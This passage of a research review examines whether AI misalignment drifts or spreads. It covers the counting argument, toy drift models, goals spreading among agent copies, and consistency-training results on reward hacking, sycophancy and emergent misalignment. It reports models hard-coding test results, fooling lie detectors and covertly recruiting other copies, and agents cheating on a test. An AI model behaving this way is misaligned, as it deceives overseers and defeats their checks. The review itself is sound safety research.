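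Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. A model can only be rewarded for bad answers that it gives, and a safety-trained model gives fewer of them. Safety training therefore protected the model in this setting, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were simply fragile.

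OpenAI's model without safety training had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and learning this may have given it much of the good character that bad training replaces. The experiment therefore rules out the loss of refusals as the main cause of malice under supervised fine-tuning, but the loss of ordinary good conduct could still be the main cause.

Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have tested each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so nobody has properly compared them. Their benchmark could help, because it measures refusals separately from eight kinds of misbehaviour. If bad training only removed refusals, models should become more willing to supply dangerous content but no more deceptive when answering ordinary questions. If it strengthened a malicious character, both willingness and deception should increase. The team found that models with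 nearly the same overall misalignment rate can differ greatly in the kinds of misbehaviour they show. Matched models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so at these settings the content of the answers caused the increase, rather than fine-tuning alone.

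## Arguments that misalignment is the natural direction of drift

The explanations so far depend on how developers train today's models, but two broader arguments would apply to almost any AI system. The first is that aligned models are rare among possible models, so repeated changes tend to lose alignment. The second is that some misaligned goals spread because they give a model a reason to spread them. Both arguments matter here because developers usually combine models more than once. A new model may learn from the outputs of its predecessor, which may have learned from an earlier model in the same way.

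### The counting argument

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from that space will probably be an X. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025), published on the blog of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, applies this argument to repeated training. Its "alignment drift hypothesis" is that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests.

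Proponents of this hypothesis compare an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in one pot is an unusual arrangement, and the random motion of molecules spreads it out. They argue that an aligned model's weights are also an unusual arrangement, so random changes should lead to a more common one. A burner can keep the pot warm, but only until its fuel runs out. Selection for alignment can similarly counteract the drift, but they expect it to stop working because models eventually find a way past any fixed test.

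The comparison doesn't favour misalignment by itself, as Clymer and colleagues point out. A covertly misaligned model is in an unusual arrangement too, since it has to work well and pass every test while pursuing something else. For drift to run from alignment to covert misalignment, three premises have to hold:

1. Covertly misaligned models take up a far larger region of the space of possible weights than aligned models that perform equally well.
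2. A path of well-performing models connects the two regions, so training can move a model across without first making it worse.
3. After many training steps, a model is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested any of these.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that the reasoning behind the first premise would also predict that neural networks only memorise. For any training set, far more functions fit the examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. One reply is to count settings of the weights instead of functions. Many settings produce the same behaviour, so the behaviours that generalise may take up much more of the space of possible weights than their number suggests. This fixes the form of the argument, but the first premise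 still lacks support because nobody has measured how much of that space aligned and covertly misaligned models occupy.

Merging experiments partly support the second premise. Averaging the weights of a safe model and a less safe copy usually produced a working model, which suggests that a path of working models connects the two. But the less safe copies weren't hiding anything, and the same path also leads from the less safe model to the safe one. Clymer and colleagues suggest that there may be a barrier to covert misalignment, because a change that helps a model fool a lie detector might damage internal representations it needs for ordinary work. Training would then push the model back.

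The third premise is true of a random walk that goes on long enough. With billions of weights, a long enough walk could take far more steps than any training run, and fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little.

### Why combining models is not a random change

Averaging puts a model between its parents, and distillation pulls a student towards its teacher. An aligned teacher therefore pulls its student towards alignment, however many misaligned models are possible. The counting argument can apply only to the unintended part of each change, such as side effects and noise in the data. Those unintended changes could still add up over many generations.

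Undirected changes don't obviously make a model malicious, though. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, even merging in random numbers diluted misalignment. A commenter on Clymer's post similarly predicted that breaking a model's fine-tuning would return it towards its pretrained behaviour, perhaps with some incoherent bad behaviour but without misaligned goals. Larger random changes would presumably ruin the model, because most settings of a network's weights produce gibberish, and aligned and malicious models are both extremely rare among them.

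In a small experiment, Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions, which neither rewarded nor discouraged alignment. Its responses to dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting itself hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned during similar training and then less so, which doesn't fit steady drift. They also mention DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness but whose written reasoning seems mostly benign. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents, though it might describe more capable ones.

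Deliberate training can also move models toward alignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues scored a series of OpenAI models on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and the scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. They also trained a model by rewarding these traits in conversations from many fields, and it did better than a matched baseline on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit. Repeated modification therefore need not make models less aligned when developers select for alignment, at least as far as tests can detect.

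### Selection with unreliable tests

Clymer's team responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that selection removes only the misalignment developers can detect, so whatever they miss can accumulate. Similarly, in reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model, a network that scores answers, the language model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring after enough training. Researchers therefore limit the number of training steps.

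A simple calculation shows when the reply works. Suppose that each modification makes an aligned model misaligned with probability a, that tests miss a share u of these cases, and that developers undo the rest. If hidden misalignment never goes away, the chance that the model is still aligned after n modifications is

(1 − au)ⁿ

With a = 1% and u = 5%, this is 61% after 1,000 modifications and under 1% after 10,000. Imperfect selection slows the drift but does not stop it, as the reply claims.

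But suppose that each modification can also turn a misaligned model back, with probability b. The chance of alignment then settles at

b ÷ (b + au)

which is 95% if b is 1%. So the reply depends on hidden misalignment being very hard to lose. Emergent misalignment isn't, since a few hundred harmless examples can remove most of it. A model that was actively hiding its goals might be much more stable, but no experiment described here measures how stable.

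Clymer and colleagues built two toy models. The first simulates 10,000 agents. Each has its own chance of becoming misaligned, and some can't be detected once they do. Developers replace every misaligned agent they detect with an aligned one that takes its attributes from the current population. Agents that drift quickly soon disappear, so the population drifts more and more slowly. Alignment falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowers alignment by about the same amount. How fast alignment falls depends heavily on how many slow-drifting agents there were at the start.

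The second toy model describes an AI system by four numbers, including its alignment and the bias of a detector that measures it. Training raises the detector's reading, and occasionally a small random change lowers true alignment. Each correction raises alignment a little but also makes the detector slightly less reliable. Eventually true alignment falls to zero while the reading stays high. If fooling the detector reduces performance, however, alignment doesn't fall all the way to zero.

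Both toy models assume that random change only ever leads towards misalignment, so they can't be evidence that drift has that direction. They illustrate how hidden misalignment would build up if it did. They also keep the detector's design fixed, whereas developers can introduce new tests. Clymer and colleagues cite work by Cundy that found lie detectors became less effective when researchers trained models against them, so a test that developers keep out of training should stay effective for longer. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless, the latter because drift may be too slow to matter.

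### Goals that give a reason to spread

The second argument doesn't need misaligned goals to be common. It appears in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* and in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, both from 2026, and has four premises:

1. While a mostly aligned model is in use, at least one copy of it takes up an ambitious long-term goal that its developers wouldn't want. An unusually ambitious task might prompt this, or the copy's reflection on its own aims, and it may need to happen only once.
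2. Almost any such goal gives the copy a reason to win over other copies, because more workers make success more likely. A short-sighted aim, such as a high score on the current task, gives little reason to do so.
3. The copy can influence others, and they adopt the goal.
4. Developers don't notice in time to stop it.

The first premise has little support so far. Most of the misalignment that Clymer and colleagues have seen resembles characters from pretraining text or habits that reinforcement learning rewarded. Redwood Research itself describes much current misbehaviour as attempts to score well on tasks. A model that aimed only to maximise its own score would report another copy's misconduct if reporting earned a reward, so we should not expect the most common kind of misalignment today to spread itself.

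The second premise is plausible, but a trait can also spread without anyone wanting it to. Agents may pass on a shortcut just because it is useful, and if they keep the notes that help with immediate work, short-sighted habits could outcompete patient plans. Traits also pass between generations of models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that a new language model is trained on an enormous number of its predecessors' answers, so it comes to resemble them. Good traits are passed on this way as much as bad ones.

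A model's reason to spread its goals also comes from their ambition and long horizon, which aligned goals can have too. A model that wanted AI systems to remain honest for decades would have reason to persuade other copies and to correct any that went wrong. Redwood contrasts ambitious misaligned goals with short-sighted or modest aims, but the fairer comparison is with ambitious good goals. Hsing's persuasive cooperator, which changed how its whole team voted, shows that a well-behaved agent can influence others in this way when its developers train it to.

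An aligned model may still be at a disadvantage. Developers might not want a model that takes charge of other models' values, so aligned copies could lack the ambition to spread their own. They would also respect limits that a misaligned copy might ignore, such as a rule against changing another agent's instructions without permission. But aligned copies can work openly and ask for help from humans, who can reset a model to its original state. Misaligned copies have to avoid notice, and those with different ambitions may get in one another's way. How well developers monitor the system probably determines which of these differences matters most.

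The last two premises assume that the misaligned copy can plan over a long period, act reliably and stealthily, and get past security measures. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently hostile, but still quite unlikely, because they aren't yet good enough at these tasks. It expects that to change soon. The agents in the July 2026 incident shared notes to cheat on a test, not to recruit for a cause.

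The experiments with agents give the argument mixed support. Das's misaligned agents could get normal ones to act for them, but Papadopoulos's benign beliefs spread more widely than the misaligned ones, and in that experiment the researchers supplied the drive to spread. A direct test would give agents good or bad goals, each either long-term or short-term, without telling them to recruit anyone, and count how often each kind of goal reached other agents.

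### Testing drift with self-training

If misalignment were the natural direction of drift, it should tend to grow when a model learns from itself. Africa and Mani (2026) tested something close to this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, for example across different samples or different wordings of a question. It mostly doesn't use human-written answers, so it need not favour good behaviour.

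They made 108 misaligned models from seven open models with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Each had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, which here means gaming a test, for instance by hard-coding the expected results.
- Emergent misalignment, produced by training on risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- A spurious correlation, in which the model judged restaurant reviews partly by whether they mentioned the ambience.

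They then applied seven methods. In the first five, the model writes its own new training answers. In the last two, it learns to respond to a prompt that invites misbehaviour as it would to a plain version of the same prompt. The table gives the average change in the misalignment rate, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion weights. The last row is a control in which the model trains on a single answer it wrote to each prompt.

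| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average rate before* | *76.1%* | *18.0%* | *77.6%* | *40.3%* |
| Pick the most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Pick the best of three differently generated answers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +2.5 |
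| Revise a first draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 | +0.1 |
| Score its own answers | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 | −2.7 |
| Match outputs on paired prompts | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 | −13.2 |
| Match activations on paired prompts | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 | +9.5 |
| Control: plain self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

Six of the seven methods increased sycophancy, while all seven reduced reward hacking and most reduced emergent misalignment. Individual runs varied widely, so Africa and Mani also counted how many improved. Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 115 of 160 runs and reward hacking in 111 of 175, but sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174. The spurious correlation weakened in almost exactly half of runs.

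The largest reductions may have come partly from damage to the models, since a model that can barely answer questions can't game a test either. After training with the two paired-prompt methods, models scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the other five methods. The exact loss is uncertain because the study's tables of general ability aren't fully consistent. This is less of a concern for the emergent misalignment results, because the judge left out incoherent answers.

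Model size may also matter. In the ten runs with 70-billion-weight models, which covered only the first five methods, emergent misalignment fell every time, by 22.2 points on average, while reward hacking rose every time, by 23.0 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may game tests more coherently, but they ran each combination only once at this size.

Their general explanation is that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts and samples, and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise. The training answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

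The same explanation predicts that consistency training should help a model whose stable behaviour is good. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed in its chat version, which had already been trained in good conduct. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) found that models that started out aligned benefited. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used the output-matching method to reduce the conditional misalignment that inoculation prompting leaves behind. These results do not seem to show a general tendency towards misalignment.

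### What happens if a model keeps training on itself

Several of these methods generate a few answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection raises the misalignment rate if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and that generating more answers raises it further. Selection lowers the rate if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned.

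In the extreme case, every misaligned answer outscores every aligned one. If p is the share of misaligned answers and the model picks the better of two, the chosen answer is misaligned unless both candidates are aligned, so the new share is

1 − (1 − p)²

If a model learned this perfectly and repeated the process, its share of misaligned answers would rise from 10% to 19%, then 34%, then 57%. If aligned answers always scored higher, the misaligned share would instead be squared each round, falling from 10% to 1% and then 0.01%. The formula is the same for both behaviours, so the outcome depends on which one scores higher.

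In the experiments, the scores were only weakly related to misalignment. High-scoring and low-scoring answers usually differed in misalignment rate by less than ten points, and training on a single unselected answer often reduced reward hacking about as much as training on answers picked from several. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the changes to a shift in the kind of text the model trained on. Selection does seem to have contributed to sycophancy, since plain self-training didn't increase it on average. When a separate reward model chose the answers, as is common in commercial training, sycophancy increased in 18 of 20 runs, but only by 1.5 points on average.

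On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The starting score was so close to zero that it had almost no room to fall. The study's main text correctly treats the rise as a loss of safety, since higher scores mean more harmful compliance, but a passage in its appendix calls it an improvement. The loss of safety fits the earlier evidence that harmless training erodes refusals.

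Africa and Mani trained each model for only one round of this process, so their results don't show whether the changes would accumulate, level off or reverse. They recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for safety again afterwards. A developer who repeated the process would need to test for each of the four faults separately, because an average could hide a rise in sycophancy behind a larger fall in reward hacking.
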